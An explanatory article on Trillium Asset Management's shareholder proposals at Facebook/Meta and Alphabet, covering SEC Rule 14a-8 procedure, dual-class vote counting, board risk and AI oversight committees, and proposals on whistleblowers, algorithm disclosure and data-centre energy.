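# Trillium Asset Management and shareholder proposals on AI risk at Big Tech

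## The firm, and how a shareholder proposal works

Trillium Asset Management is a Boston firm that invests money for clients who want social and environmental criteria considered as well as financial ones. The shares it buys for them carry the right, under US securities rules, to file a shareholder proposal, which is a request to the company's board that shareholders vote on at the annual meeting. Trillium has filed such proposals for more than thirty years, on subjects from oil spills to sweatshops. In recent years it has filed them at Facebook and at Alphabet, Google's parent, about how directors oversee the risks of the companies' own technology, including AI.

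These proposals are advisory, so even a majority would not bind the company. At Facebook and Alphabet a majority is out of reach anyway, because the founders hold shares with extra votes. A proposal's possible effect there depends on the procedure around the vote and on how one interprets the count.

### Trillium and its owners

Joan Bavaria (1943–2008) founded the firm in 1982 as Franklin Research & Development. According to Trillium, she also co-founded the trade body now called US SIF in 1984 and, in 1989, Ceres, a non-profit that organises companies and investors on environmental questions. Kolluri's *An Impact Pioneer*, a history from the firm's archive, traces her approach to the Interfaith Center on Corporate Responsibility (ICCR), a coalition of religious investors that pressed for divestment from companies doing business in apartheid South Africa. Bavaria applied the same approach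 to the environment, labour and discrimination.

After the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989, Bavaria and other members of Ceres drafted the Valdez Principles, a ten-point code of environmental conduct, and Trillium filed a proposal asking Exxon to adopt it. The proposal took 9.5% of the vote. The filers had expected 5% to 7%, and Kolluri considers the result remarkable. Other early filings were followed by policy changes. Johnson & Johnson wrote a ban on workplace discrimination after a 1995 proposal on sexual orientation, and Home Depot agreed in 1999 to stop selling wood from endangered forests, a year after Trillium and three environmental groups had filed a proposal there. These are the firm's own accounts, and they do not separate the effect of the proposals from that of any other pressure on the companies.

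Jonas Kron has led this work. Kolluri's undated history lists him as senior vice-president and director of shareholder advocacy, and Susan Baker, who presented the Valdez proposal at Exxon's meeting, as vice-president. Either title may have changed since. Kron complains in the history about changes to the rules: "Every ten years or so, companies try and move the goal posts."

Perpetual, an Australian financial group, has owned Trillium since 2020. When it announced the sale that January, Trillium (2020) promised no change to its team, investment process or advocacy. The deal closed on 30 June, and Trillium (2020) said it would keep its brand and its own management under Matthew Patsky, who was then chief executive. Trillium had $3.8 billion under advisement at the time and $4.98 billion by 31 March 2026. It manages $3.93 billion of the latter amount itself, and most of the rest is in model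 portfolios, which other firms run on its recommendations.

The Swedish private equity firm EQT began bidding for Perpetual in July 2026, at A$21.64 a share. Randall (2026), in *EQT raises Perpetual takeover bid for the fourth time*, covered the bidding through to September. Perpetual (2026) still listed Trillium among the firms it owned on 27 July. A month later Perpetual (2026) gave EQT limited access to non-public information to help it try to improve its offer. Colliander (2026), in *EQT:s miljardjakt går trögare*, reported that the board then rejected what EQT described as its final bid, A$22.50 a share, and ended the talks. Speculation about a new bid had resumed by 1 October, according to Stenlund (2026), in *Perpetual sa nej till EQT:s bud*. So Trillium had not changed hands by then. It is unclear whether a takeover would include Trillium. Randall wrote that any EQT deal would exclude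 Perpetual's operations in the United States and Canada, but Perpetual's August announcement does not confirm this.

### From a private letter to a printed ballot

Most proposals begin with a private conversation. Trillium's dealings with Elevance Health, a large US health insurer, followed the usual order. In August 2025 the firm raised concerns about Elevance's donations to partisan political groups, and in September it met the company's leadership. According to Trillium's *Q2 2026 Shareholder Advocacy Impact Report* (2026), Elevance defended the spending at that meeting but could not point to a measurable return on it. In November Trillium filed a proposal asking for an independent study of the effects of ending such donations. In May 2026 the proposal received 8.7% of the vote.

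Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) Rule 14a-8 requires a US-listed company to print a qualifying shareholder proposal in its proxy statement, the document sent to shareholders before the meeting that lists the items up for a vote and the board's recommendation on each. For the 2026 meetings, a filer qualified by having held at least $2,000 of the company's stock for three years, $15,000 for two, or $25,000 for one. The proposal, including its supporting argument, could be up to 500 words long. Several investors often file together, with a lead filer who submits and negotiates the proposal and others who join as co-filers. The required holdings are small enough that a firm of Trillium's size can file at the largest companies in the world. Without the rule, it would have to pay to mail its proposal to all their shareholders.

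The company can try to exclude the proposal on grounds listed in Rule 14a-8, including that the proposal deals with ordinary business, that the company has already substantially implemented it, or that earlier versions drew too few votes. For decades, companies that wanted to use one of these grounds asked SEC staff for a no-action letter, in which the staff say they will not recommend enforcement if the company leaves the proposal out. That practice has changed since 2025, and Trillium encountered the change at BJ's Wholesale Club, a US retail chain.

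BJ's set a target for cutting its greenhouse gas emissions in 2022 and dropped it in 2024. A Trillium proposal on the subject won 30.4% of the vote in 2025, but the company took no action, so Trillium refiled for 2026. BJ's then announced that it would exclude the proposal, relying on what Trillium calls a new and permissive SEC policy. Trillium responded by preparing an independent proxy solicitation, a little-used procedure in which an investor sends shareholders its own ballot and asks for authority to cast their votes. It planned to add four proposals on corporate governance to that ballot alongside the original one. BJ's then agreed to print the proposal after all, but two days before the meeting it asked whether Trillium would withdraw altogether.

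A filer can withdraw a proposal at any time before the meeting, and normally does so in exchange for a concession. Trillium signed its agreement with BJ's the day before the vote. The company promised to publish a report on how it would reduce emissions, and to give Trillium a meeting with a board member and regular check-ins while it prepared the report. Trillium had some leverage because it had won nearly a third of the votes the year before. On paper, a signed agreement is the better outcome for a filer because it commits the company to at least a document, whereas an advisory vote is not binding. Withdrawn proposals have no vote count, so anyone who judges the method by vote percentages will miss these agreements.

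If the two sides reach no agreement, the company prints the proposal with the board's reply. Alphabet's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders and Proxy Statement* (2026), dated 24 April for a meeting on 5 June, shows the standard layout. Each proposal appears in the filer's words, followed by the board's statement of opposition and the majority needed to pass. Alphabet's board opposed all ten shareholder proposals that year. A shareholder who returns a proxy without marking a choice on one of these proposals is counted as voting against it.

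Filers campaign during the six weeks between the proxy statement and the meeting. A filer can publish an exempt solicitation, a public filing that urges other shareholders to vote a certain way without asking for authority to cast their votes. It is much cheaper than the independent solicitation that Trillium prepared for BJ's, and it isn't bound by the 500-word limit, so the filer has room to answer the board. Filers mainly need to persuade institutional investors. Index funds and pension funds hold stock in thousands of companies, and many of them buy voting recommendations from proxy advisers, chiefly Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS) and Glass Lewis. A recommendation can sway many smaller managers, but it does not decide the vote of a large manager with its own policy. Trillium's account of the 2026 season describes the large asset managers as retreating from environmental and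 social proposals.

Rule 14a-8 allows a company to leave out a proposal on substantially the same subject as one that shareholders voted on in the past five years, if the latest vote was within the past three years and support was too low. The threshold is 5% after one vote, 15% after two, and 25% after three or more. A proposal that never passes can therefore return indefinitely, as long as it keeps meeting these thresholds. SEC staff have counted only votes for and against, ignoring abstentions. They make no allowance for who cast the votes, so a controlling founder's votes against a proposal can make the thresholds much harder to reach.

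### Counting votes at Alphabet

Alphabet has dual-class shares, meaning that one class carries more votes per share than the class sold to the public. A third class carries no votes. The structure below comes from *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), an analysis that takes its vote totals from the company's Form 8-K of 11 June 2026 and its share counts from the proxy statement.

| Class | Shares | Votes per share | Share of all stock | Share of votes |
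|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, sold to the public | 5,824 million | 1 | 48.1% | 41.1% |
| B, held almost entirely by insiders | 836 million | 10 | 6.9% | 58.9% |
| C, sold to the public and used to pay staff | 5,456 million | 0 | 45.0% | 0% |

Two of the Class B holders, the founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together control 52.7% of the votes. BlackRock, the largest outside holder that the proxy statement discloses, has 2.5%. Even if Trillium had invested every dollar it advises on in Alphabet, it would have owned less than 0.2% of the company, based on the market value of almost $3 trillion given in another investor's proposal on the same ballot.

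A proposal passes at Alphabet if it wins a majority of the voting power present at the meeting, with Class A and Class B counted together. If Class B votes against, no proposal can pass, whatever everyone else thinks. This is why filers at such companies quote a second number, the independent vote, which is an estimate of support among shareholders other than insiders. It has to be an estimate because Alphabet does not publish results by class. The usual method assumes that all the insiders voted and that all of them followed the board. One then takes the votes in favour and divides them by the votes cast minus the insiders' votes:

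independent vote = votes for ÷ (votes cast − insiders' votes)

Trillium's own 2026 proposal, which asked Alphabet to explain how it would meet its climate commitments given the energy demand of AI and data centres, shows how support is calculated. Shareholders cast about 907 million votes for it and 11,427 million against, with some 36 million abstentions. The official result depends slightly on whether abstentions count as votes cast. If they do, the total is 12,370 million and support is 7.3%. If they don't, the total is 12,334 million and support is 7.4%, the figure Trillium reports.

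The larger disagreement is over whose votes to exclude. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* excludes all 8,358 million Class B votes, which leaves about 4,013 million and gives 22.6%. Trillium reports an independent vote of 19.6% but does not show its calculation. Excluding only the votes of Alphabet's directors and executive officers reproduces Trillium's figure. Together they hold 54.3% of the 14,181 million votes outstanding, or about 7,700 million.

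| Votes taken out | Abstentions | Votes left | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | counted | 12,370 million | 7.3% |
| None | ignored | 12,334 million | 7.4% |
| All Class B | counted | 4,013 million | 22.6% |
| Directors and officers | counted | 4,670 million | 19.4% |
| Directors and officers | ignored | 4,634 million | 19.6% |

The last row matches Trillium's number and ignores abstentions, as Trillium's 7.4% does, so it is a plausible but unconfirmed reconstruction. The two methods differ in how they treat roughly 650 million Class B votes that belong to people outside the board and the executive group. The estimate is higher if these people are counted as insiders and lower if they are counted as ordinary shareholders who voted no. Neither choice is wrong, but readers need to know which one was used to interpret a percentage described as "independent".

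Trillium's proposal at Alphabet won 7.3% of the vote, or about 20% after adjusting for the founders' extra votes. At NextEra Energy, a US power company where no founder holds extra votes, a first-time Trillium climate proposal won 34.6% in May 2026. The founders' extra votes explain much of the gap between the two results, but not all of it. On either method of adjustment, more than three-quarters of the outside votes at Alphabet went against Trillium or abstained.

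The insiders' votes also count towards the refiling bar. If all Class B votes are cast against a proposal and turnout stays at its 2026 level, the proposal needs about 16% of the remaining votes to reach 5% of the total, about 47% to reach 15%, and about 78% to reach 25%. Trillium's climate proposal may already have missed its bar. Trillium lists it as a first-year proposal, which would need only 5%, but the year-on-year table in *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* treats it as a repeat of a 2025 proposal on climate goals that drew 8.19%. If the two address substantially the same subject, 2026 was the second vote, the bar was 15%, and Alphabet would have grounds to exclude the proposal in 2027. The analysis concludes that the proposal can return, but only because it applies the 15% bar after three years, when the rule applies it after two votes.

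### One share, one vote

Some investors challenge the share structure itself. At Alphabet's 2026 meeting, the pension plan of NorthStar Asset Management, as lead filer, and Mercy Investment Services, as co-filer, asked the board to take all practicable steps towards giving every share one vote. They proposed phasing out the old structure over seven years or another period the board could justify. Trillium was not a filer, though its own proposals would benefit as much as anyone's from the change.

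The filers' case, as Alphabet printed it, is about accountability. Page and Brin have stepped down from running the company but still control it, while owning less than 11% of the voting stock. The filers add that it was mainly the insiders' ten-vote shares that allowed Alphabet to create the non-voting Class C stock over other shareholders' opposition, and that the company now pays its employees partly in that stock. The board answers that the structure protects management from short-term pressure and lets it make long-term bets, with its work on AI as the leading example, and that an independent chair and independent committees keep management accountable. Alphabet's strong returns do not show that the share structure produced them. The board's second point also has a weakness, because the directors who are supposed to hold management accountable are elected by shareholders, and two of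 their fellow directors hold most of the votes.

The proposal received 3,847 million votes for and 8,503 million against, or 31.1% support. Support has barely changed in recent years. It was 30.6% in 2025, and 30.7% in 2023 based on the totals in Alphabet's *2023 Annual Meeting of Stockholders*. Only about 32% of the votes cast in 2026 came from outside Class B, so 31.1% is close to the most that any proposal can get when Class B opposes it. Excluding Class B, support was an estimated 96%. The filers calculated the same figure for 2025 as 98%.

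These very high figures assume that no Class B shares voted yes. Removing only the directors' and officers' votes, which seems to be how Trillium reached its 19.6%, lowers the 2026 figure to about 82%. Even so, outside shareholders at Alphabet favour equal voting rights by a very large margin, while most of them declined to ask for a report on data centres and climate targets. The founders' control explains why both proposals failed, but it overrode the other voters' wishes only on equal voting rights.

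Facebook, which renamed itself Meta in 2021, has the same kind of structure. Its Class B shares carry ten votes each, and Mark Zuckerberg holds enough of them to decide any ballot alone. Shareholders have repeatedly proposed one vote per share at the company's annual meetings, and his votes have defeated the proposal. Trillium's best-known filings at Facebook asked for changes to the board rather than to the share structure.

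## Facebook: a board risk committee and an independent chair

In October 2017, Trillium asked Facebook's board to publish a report on the merits of a separate board committee to oversee risk, according to Trillium Asset Management's *Barron's Covers Shareholder Proposal Filed at Facebook* (2018). As You Sow, a shareholder-advocacy non-profit, gives the filing date as January 2018 in *Facebook*, an entry in its database of proposals. Both dates are before the scandal that drew attention to the proposal.

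The proposal does not mention AI. Trillium argued that Facebook's technology and scale had made the company's effects on society hard to understand. It cited investigations into Russian meddling in US elections, advertisers who had been able to target users with offensive terms, and reports that people smugglers had broadcast the torture of migrants to extort ransoms. Facebook could deal with each problem as it arose, but Trillium wanted directors to take a wider view. The board had left risk to its audit committee, which Trillium thought had too many other duties.

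### The scandal and the vote

In March 2018 news broke that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained the personal data of more than 50 million Facebook users. On 19 March Trillium wrote in *Investors Demand Action from Facebook as Controversies Mount* (2018) that this was the latest in a string of controversies and the kind of event that had led it to file its shareholder proposal. In April Congress questioned Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's founder, chairman and chief executive.

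On 17 April Trillium Asset Management (2018) published an exempt solicitation, a seven-page letter signed by Jonas Kron and his colleague Allan Pearce. They called Facebook's approach "whack-a-mole" and its problems a failure of governance. They pointed out that risk came near the end of the audit committee's charter, which lists the committee's oversight responsibilities. No director's biography mentioned risk, and as far as Trillium knew the company had no chief risk officer. They also wrote that the scandal had wiped out $90 billion of market value between 16 and 27 March. Part of that loss had reversed by the time the letter came out, when Reuters' *Investor urges Facebook to set up risk oversight committee* (2018) put it at nearly $47 billion.

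Trillium's model was Microsoft, which created a board committee in 2002, under an antitrust settlement with the US government, to oversee its compliance with competition law. When the settlement ended in 2012, the board kept the committee and widened its work to public policy and social responsibility. The example supports Trillium's claim that such a committee can help a company under scrutiny. It is weaker support for shareholder proposals, because Microsoft set up the committee to satisfy the government.

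Facebook's board opposed the proposal. It considered a separate committee inefficient and told shareholders that the board and its existing committees had "sufficient time and resources" to oversee risk. Reuters reported that a spokeswoman repeated that position on the day of Trillium's letter. Trillium owned about 73,000 Facebook shares, roughly 0.003% of those represented at the meeting.

Shareholders voted on 31 May. Facebook's *Form 8-K* (2018) reports 696 million votes for and 5,326 million against, or 11.6% support. Open MIC, a non-profit that had helped to develop the proposal, first estimated support among independent shareholders at "almost 50 percent", in *Nearly Half of Independent Facebook Shareholders Buck Company Recommendations*, and later at more than 45%. Removing all the Class B votes present at the meeting gives about 44%. On any of these estimates, the proposal fell short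 of a majority among outside shareholders, but it did about twice as well with them as Trillium's 2026 climate proposal did at Alphabet.

### The new charter

On 14 June, two weeks after the meeting, the board renamed the audit committee the Audit & Risk Oversight Committee and gave it a new charter. The table compares Trillium's request and its description of the committee's old duties with Facebook's *Audit & Risk Oversight Committee Charter* (2018). The FTC is the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection regulator, which reached a privacy settlement with Facebook in 2011.

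| Subject | Trillium's request | Old charter | Charter of 14 June 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | Report on the merits of a separate risk committee | Audit committee | Same committee, renamed |
| Main purpose | Risk as the sole focus | Accounts, financial reporting, the auditor | Adds internal audit and "certain risk exposures" |
| Financial and enterprise risk | A company-wide view | Discuss with management | Review at least yearly |
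| Privacy and data use | Cited as a problem | General risk duty only | Yearly review, including compliance with the FTC settlement and EU data law |
| Community safety | Cited as a problem | General risk duty only | Yearly review of the main ways Facebook's services can facilitate harm |
| Cybersecurity | Raised only in the April letter | General risk duty only | Yearly review |

The board made the audit committee responsible for many of the subjects Trillium had raised, but did not create the separate risk committee Trillium had proposed. Trillium had argued that the audit committee was already too busy to oversee risk properly. The committee's new charter required its members to have accounting or financial experience, but no experience of privacy or public safety, and allowed them to rely on what management told them. The revised charter also did not meet the proposal's request for a public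 report.

Kron nevertheless welcomed "an important and necessary change". He expected it to reduce the number of serious controversies, "depending on implementation".

### How much the proposal contributed

Open MIC's *Following Pressure From Shareholders, Facebook Board Adopts New Focus* credits shareholders with the board's new focus. The sequence of events gives this some support. The board was still opposing the proposal in mid-April, a month after the scandal broke and days after Zuckerberg appeared before Congress. Publicity alone had not changed its position by then. It acted after the vote, on subjects the filers had raised.

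The two-week gap is weaker evidence than it looks, though, because the board may routinely revise its charters in early summer. Facebook holds its annual meeting in late May, and later charters took effect around the same time, on 30 May 2024 and 1 June 2025.

Regulators clearly influenced the content. The privacy duties refer to the FTC settlement and to the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU law which took effect on 25 May 2018. Other investors were also pressing the company, including New York City's comptroller, who acts for the city's pension funds and had written to the board in March to demand governance reforms. In another proposal on the 2018 ballot, the investment firm Arjuna Capital and New York State's pension fund asked for a report on how Facebook governed content such as election interference and hate speech. Open MIC put that proposal's support among independent shareholders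 at 41%. The new duty on community safety addresses that proposal at least as directly as it addresses Trillium's.

Facebook did not announce the change, according to Open MIC, and the charter contains no explanation for it. The Investor Alliance for Human Rights (2022), later summarizing the case, attributed the new name to "public pressure", which could cover all of these causes. Most plausibly, the scandal and the regulators gave the board a reason to show closer oversight, and the proposal drew attention to the audit committee's charter as the place to do it. Trillium probably contributed to the change, but the board might have changed the charter anyway.

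Other investors later questioned whether the renamed committee was working and asked for an independent assessment of its performance, citing continued revelations about harmful content and Instagram's effects on girls. One version of the proposal won 10.46% of the vote, according to *Performance Review of Audit and Risk Oversight Committee at FACEBOOK, INC*, an entry in the database of the investor network Principles for Responsible Investment. Harrington Investments, the union federation AFL-CIO and the campaign group Ekō filed a version for the 2023 meeting.

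### The independent chair

Trillium's 2018 letter described a risk committee as one of several necessary reforms. Another was to separate the roles of chairman and chief executive. Zuckerberg had held both since 2012, so he led the board that was supposed to supervise him.

Shareholders had already voted on an independent chair in 2017. *Angry Facebook Shareholders Fail to Dislodge Mark Zuckerberg as Chairman* (Abril, 2019) attributed that proposal to "a group of shareholders" without naming them. Trillium, which does not claim the proposal as its own, put support among independent shareholders at 51%. The 2018 ballot had no such proposal.

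In October 2018 Trillium filed a proposal for an independent chair for the 2019 meeting, together with the New York City Comptroller and the state treasurers of Illinois, Rhode Island and Pennsylvania. The treasurers of Connecticut, Oregon and Massachusetts later supported it. These officials invest public money and answer to voters, so their involvement gave the proposal much more political weight than a firm of Trillium's size could have alone.

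Kron presented the proposal at the meeting on 30 May 2019. His speech, published by Trillium Asset Management (2019), was about "the risk of concentrating too much power in one person – any person". He argued that Facebook's social effects were wide and hard to control, and that combining the two roles had prevented the board from overseeing them properly. He also said that both jobs were too demanding for one person. Facebook had a lead independent director, an outside director who acts as a counterweight to the chairman, and had recently clarified her powers. Kron said she still lacked a chair's authority. He named Alphabet, Apple, Autodesk and Microsoft as successful companies with independent chairs.

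At the same meeting, a shareholder asked the lead independent director, Susan Desmond-Hellmann, whether she would call a board session about giving the chairman's role to someone else. She said she would not, and that she and the board were comfortable with Zuckerberg in both roles. When Natasha Lamb of Arjuna Capital asked Zuckerberg whether he would step down as chairman, he talked about government regulation instead.

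The proposal received 1,139 million votes for and 4,546 million against, or 20.0% support. Trillium Asset Management's *Dramatic 68% vote for Independent Board Chair Strengthens Investors' Call for Change* (2019) estimates the independent vote by subtracting 4,011 million insider votes from the total. That leaves 1,675 million votes, 68% of them in favour. Removing all the Class B votes present gives the same percentage, so the choice of method doesn't affect the result here, as it does at Alphabet. Before the meeting, Trillium had told shareholders that even 30% or 40% would send a powerful message.

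Much of the support for an independent chair came from shareholders who also voted to keep Zuckerberg on the board. Facebook's *Form 8-K* (2019) shows that shareholders withheld only 553 million votes from his re-election as a director. At least 586 million of the 1,139 million votes for an independent chair, slightly more than half, must therefore have come from shares that were also voted for him.

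Trillium refiled the proposal for the 2020 meeting. Trillium Asset Management's *Facebook, Inc* (2020) asked for a policy that the chair be independent "whenever possible", with an exemption if no independent director was willing to serve. The proposal received 19.5% of all votes and an estimated 63.8% of the independent vote. Shareholders filed it again after 2020, according to PRI, but it was not on the 2026 ballot.

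Zuckerberg is still chairman and chief executive. In Meta's *Proxy Statement* (2026), the board defends this arrangement by saying that he knows the business better than anyone and, as the largest shareholder, has a stake in its long-term success. It presents the lead independent director, now Robert Kimmitt, as the counterbalance. Kimmitt helps set the board's agenda, can add items to it, can call special meetings, and leads sessions without management. The independent directors appoint him each year.

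These powers answer part of Kron's objection, since Kimmitt can put a subject before the board even if Zuckerberg would rather not discuss it. But Zuckerberg presides over the full board's meetings. Separating the roles would let someone else lead the board's supervision of him, though he could still vote that person off the board, as the founders could at Alphabet. Trillium acknowledged this problem in its 2018 letter by also calling for changes to the dual-class shares.

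### Oversight of AI at Meta today

In June 2025 Meta's board disbanded the committee that the company had renamed in 2018, along with a separate privacy and product compliance committee, and divided their work between two new committees.

Meta's board has a risk and strategy committee. It resembles the committee Trillium proposed in 2017 in that it is separate from the audit committee and has risk in its name, but its duties are mostly about strategy. Under Meta's *Charter of the Risk & Strategy Committee* (2025), it reviews strategic priorities, new technology, partnerships and lines of business, and advises the board on balancing growth against risk. The charter does not mention AI. The committee met twice in 2025. Its chair is Charles Songhurst, a technology investor, and Meta lists experience in AI among his qualifications.

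Meta's *Charter of the Audit & Privacy Committee* (2025) gives the committee oversight of "product compliance", including for cybersecurity, generative AI, young people's health and the integrity of the platforms. It sets no schedule for reviewing generative AI. The charter's privacy duties are far more detailed. Management must brief the committee on privacy every quarter. The committee must also approve the choice of an independent assessor, who must meet it without management present. These duties relate to a privacy programme that Meta adopted to comply with an FTC order of April 2020. The order is binding, unlike a shareholder proposal, and that probably explains much of the difference in detail.

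Meta's *Privacy & Product Compliance Committee Charter* (2024) had broader wording on AI than the two 2025 charters. It covered "Artificial Intelligence development and implementation", although it too treated AI as a matter of product compliance. Neither 2025 charter mentions AI development or keeps the 2018 duty to review the main ways the company's services could undermine public safety. Kimmitt told shareholders in 2026 that the full board had overseen Meta's AI strategy, including its infrastructure spending and its development of frontier models, the most advanced kind. But the charters do not explicitly assign the risks of developing those models to either committee, so shareholders have little basis for holding a particular group of directors accountable.

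Trillium's record at Meta mainly concerns board structure. Other investors led the AI proposals there, including Arjuna Capital, Open MIC and Ekō, which filed one in 2024 on misinformation from generative AI. The 2026 ballot also had a proposal on Meta's climate commitments and the energy demand of AI, worded much like the one Trillium filed at Alphabet.

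## Alphabet: whistleblowers, algorithms, AI oversight and data-centre energy

Trillium's own proposals on AI were at Alphabet. The first, in 2020, was about employees who raise ethical concerns. Later proposals covered the company's algorithms, its board's responsibility for AI, and the electricity its data centres use.

| Meeting | Trillium's request | Support |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Outside review of whistleblower policies | 10.4% |
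| 2022 | More information on algorithmic systems | 19% |
| 2023 | The same | 17.0% |
| 2024 | Make a board committee responsible for AI | 7.4% |
| 2025 | Show whether and how Alphabet will meet its 2030 climate goals | 8.2% |
| 2026 | Explain how it will meet its climate commitments given AI's energy demand | 7.3% |

### Whistleblowers

In 2020 Trillium filed a proposal asking Alphabet's board to oversee an outside review of how well the company's whistleblower policies protected human rights, and to publish a report on it. It refiled the proposal for the 2021 meeting with new evidence. Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's AI ethics team, had left in December 2020 after a dispute over a research paper. Gebru says Google fired her, while Google says it accepted her resignation. The refiled proposal, Trillium Asset Management's *Alphabet* (2021), adopts her account and cites an open letter of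 protest signed by thousands of employees.

In the same month, the National Labor Relations Board, a US agency that enforces labour law, alleged that Google had illegally fired and spied on employees who were organising. Trillium also pointed to former employees who reported retaliation after objecting to projects they believed enabled censorship, surveillance or war. Its financial argument relied on a 2019 George Washington University study, in which more whistleblower reports were associated with fewer and smaller government fines and lawsuits. That association doesn't show that a review of Alphabet's policies would have reduced its fines or lawsuits.

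Google fired Margaret Mitchell, the ethics team's other leader, in February 2021. Open MIC, a non-profit, helped to organise the proposal. Its *Alphabet shareholder pushes Google for better whistleblower protections* quotes its associate director, Hannah Lucal, who accused Google of using data-security rules as an excuse to retaliate against worker organisers. Andrew Gainer-Dewar, a Google engineer and union member, said that staff needed to be able to speak up "if a project goes off the rails". A whistleblower policy matters for AI because outsiders see little of what Google is developing and often depend on employees to tell them about problems.

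The proposal won 10.38% of the vote, according to PRI's *Report on Whistleblower Policies and Practices Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*. The Universities Superannuation Scheme, a large British pension fund, was among its supporters.

### Algorithms

Trillium next asked Alphabet to publish more information about its algorithmic systems. It left the details to management, but suggested covering how Google targets and delivers advertisements, how often its systems make errors, and how they affect users' speech and experiences.

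Trillium Asset Management's *Alphabet, Inc* (2022) mostly cited evidence about discrimination and extremism. The news site The Markup had found that Google blocked advertisers from using 83.9% of social and racial justice terms. A New Zealand royal commission had concluded that YouTube content radicalised the man who killed 51 people at two Christchurch mosques in 2019. Trillium also listed bills in Congress and the EU's planned Digital Services Act, which would force companies to disclose some of this information anyway.

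This version did go to a vote. It won 19%, or 56% of outside shareholders by Trillium's estimate.

Trillium repeated the request word for word in *Alphabet Inc* (2023). By then generative AI had become a public issue, and Kron listed former Alphabet employees who had warned about the technology in his speech at the meeting. He said this "steady stream of voices" should concern investors, according to IR Impact's *Investors call on Google bosses to be more transparent on AI*. The board replied that it had to balance transparency against protecting users and their privacy. It thought the extra disclosure would not be meaningful and could be harmful.

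The board's concern about disclosing how a system ranks or filters content is reasonable, since spammers could exploit those details. Publishing error rates seems less likely to hurt users. But Trillium left management so much discretion that Alphabet could have satisfied the request with a modest addition to its existing reports.

Alphabet counted 2,178 million votes for the 2023 proposal and 10,618 million against. The equal-voting proposal on the same ballot, which won 3,943 million votes, allows a rough estimate of support among outside shareholders. If none of those votes came from insiders, outside shareholders cast at least 3,943 million votes, and at most 55% of their votes went to Trillium's proposal. The true figure was probably close to 55%, because nearly all outside shareholders favour equal voting.

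### A committee responsible for AI

For the 2024 meeting, Trillium asked the board to amend the charter of the Audit and Compliance Committee to state that the committee was responsible for overseeing Alphabet's AI activities. The committee would also have to ensure that management fully implemented the company's AI Principles. Mercy Investment Services, which invests for a Catholic religious order, co-filed the proposal.

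Google had published those principles in 2018. The proposal, which the Investor Alliance for Human Rights published in full, lists seven of them:

- be socially beneficial;
- avoid creating or reinforcing unfair bias;
- be built and tested for safety;
- be accountable to people;
- incorporate privacy design principles;
- uphold high standards of scientific excellence;
- be made available for uses that accord with the principles.

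Trillium argued that Google was not living up to them. It cited a *New York Times* report that Google was testing generative AI for at least 21 kinds of task, including giving life advice. It also cited a reviewer who called the September 2023 release of Bard, then Google's chatbot, "a mess" when connected to users' email and documents. Google promised privacy, but warned people not to give Bard anything they wouldn't want a reviewer to see. Trillium also pointed to reports questioning whether Alphabet could comply with laws protecting children.

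In May 2024 Trillium Asset Management's *Notice of Exempt Solicitation* (2024) made the case at greater length. By then Trillium had a more prominent example. In February Google's Gemini model had generated historically inaccurate images of people, and the company had suspended the feature. Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, called the problems "completely unacceptable" and promised structural changes. In Trillium's view, Alphabet was rushing products out and then diverting resources to repair them. The example supports Trillium's complaint about haste, but it doesn't show that a committee that meets a few times a year would have caught the fault.

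Trillium again cited Microsoft as a precedent, because the charter of its Environmental, Social, and Public Policy Committee included "responsible artificial intelligence". This precedent is better than the one Trillium had used at Facebook, because it closely matches the request and comes from a direct competitor. It shows that such a charter is practical, though Trillium offered no evidence that the charter had made Microsoft's AI safer.

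Trillium also applied criteria from the proxy adviser ISS, which had described three acceptable forms of board oversight of AI. In the first, the full board or a committee is responsible for AI, or the company says that either one considered AI during the year. In the second, at least one director has expertise in AI. In the third, the company has an AI ethics board or a similar body. Trillium wrote that Alphabet appeared to meet none of these, setting aside what it called "unsupported assertions" by the board.

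This was the weakest part of the letter. Alphabet's *Notice of 2024 Annual Meeting of Stockholders and Proxy Statement* (2024) describes regular discussions of AI by the full board, which seems to meet the first criterion. The directors also included Google's founders and the computer scientist John Hennessy. Outsiders could not check how thorough the discussions were, but the criteria as Trillium summarised them did not require that.

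Trillium's argument about accountability was stronger. If the charter gave a committee responsibility for AI, shareholders would know which directors to question, vote against or sue when something went wrong. Trillium suspected, without direct evidence, that the board was resisting in order to limit its own liability.

The board replied that the proposal would change nothing. It said the full board was ultimately responsible for risk and discussed AI "regularly and extensively", and that the audit committee already received management reports on new AI technology. It also said the committee's charter covered AI through broader categories, such as privacy, legal risk, child safety, and civil and human rights, which kept the committee "nimble and flexible". The board added that a subject's absence from the charter did not indicate how much attention the committee gave it.

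That last point is true, but the board did not apply it consistently. In the same document, while opposing a proposal on targeted advertising, it reassured shareholders that the charter "specifically codified" oversight of human rights. If a written duty was evidence of oversight there, it would have had some value for AI too. EdenTree, a British fund manager that supported Trillium, accepted that the committee was already overseeing AI but still wanted the duty in writing, according to PRI.

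Trillium may, however, have overestimated what shareholders would do with a named duty. Only 1.2% of votes in 2024 went against Roger Ferguson, the committee's chair, according to Alphabet's Form 8-K. The founders' votes would have protected him in any case. A named duty would have been more useful in court or in private meetings than in an election.

The proposal covers rushed and unreliable products, bias, privacy, harm to children and the cost of new regulation. It also covers harm to the wider economy, which would affect diversified investors through their other shares. The May letter adds national security and falling public trust. Neither document discusses loss of human control over AI systems, and neither proposes any technical safety measures, such as tests for dangerous capabilities, conditions for releasing a model or protection against theft. The closest provision is the principle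 that AI should be "built and tested for safety". The committee would have had to ensure that management followed this principle, but Google would still have chosen the tests.

The proposal won 935 million votes, or 7.4%. By the same calculation as for 2023, that was at most 24% of outside shareholders, less than half the support for algorithm disclosure a year earlier. Investors were still interested in AI, since two other proposals on the 2024 ballot, on AI misinformation and AI-driven advertising, won 17.6% and 18.5%. Both asked for a report or an assessment, so outside shareholders seem to have been much more willing to ask Alphabet for information than to tell its board how to divide its work.

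### Fewer named duties

In February 2025 Google replaced the principles that Trillium had wanted the committee to enforce. The new set had three headings: bold innovation, responsible development and deployment, and collaborative progress. Google dropped its list of applications it would not pursue, which had included weapons and surveillance that violated international norms. The board had cited that list to shareholders less than a year before. The change exposed a gap in Trillium's proposal, which would have made directors responsible for implementing the principles but would not have stopped the company from rewriting them.

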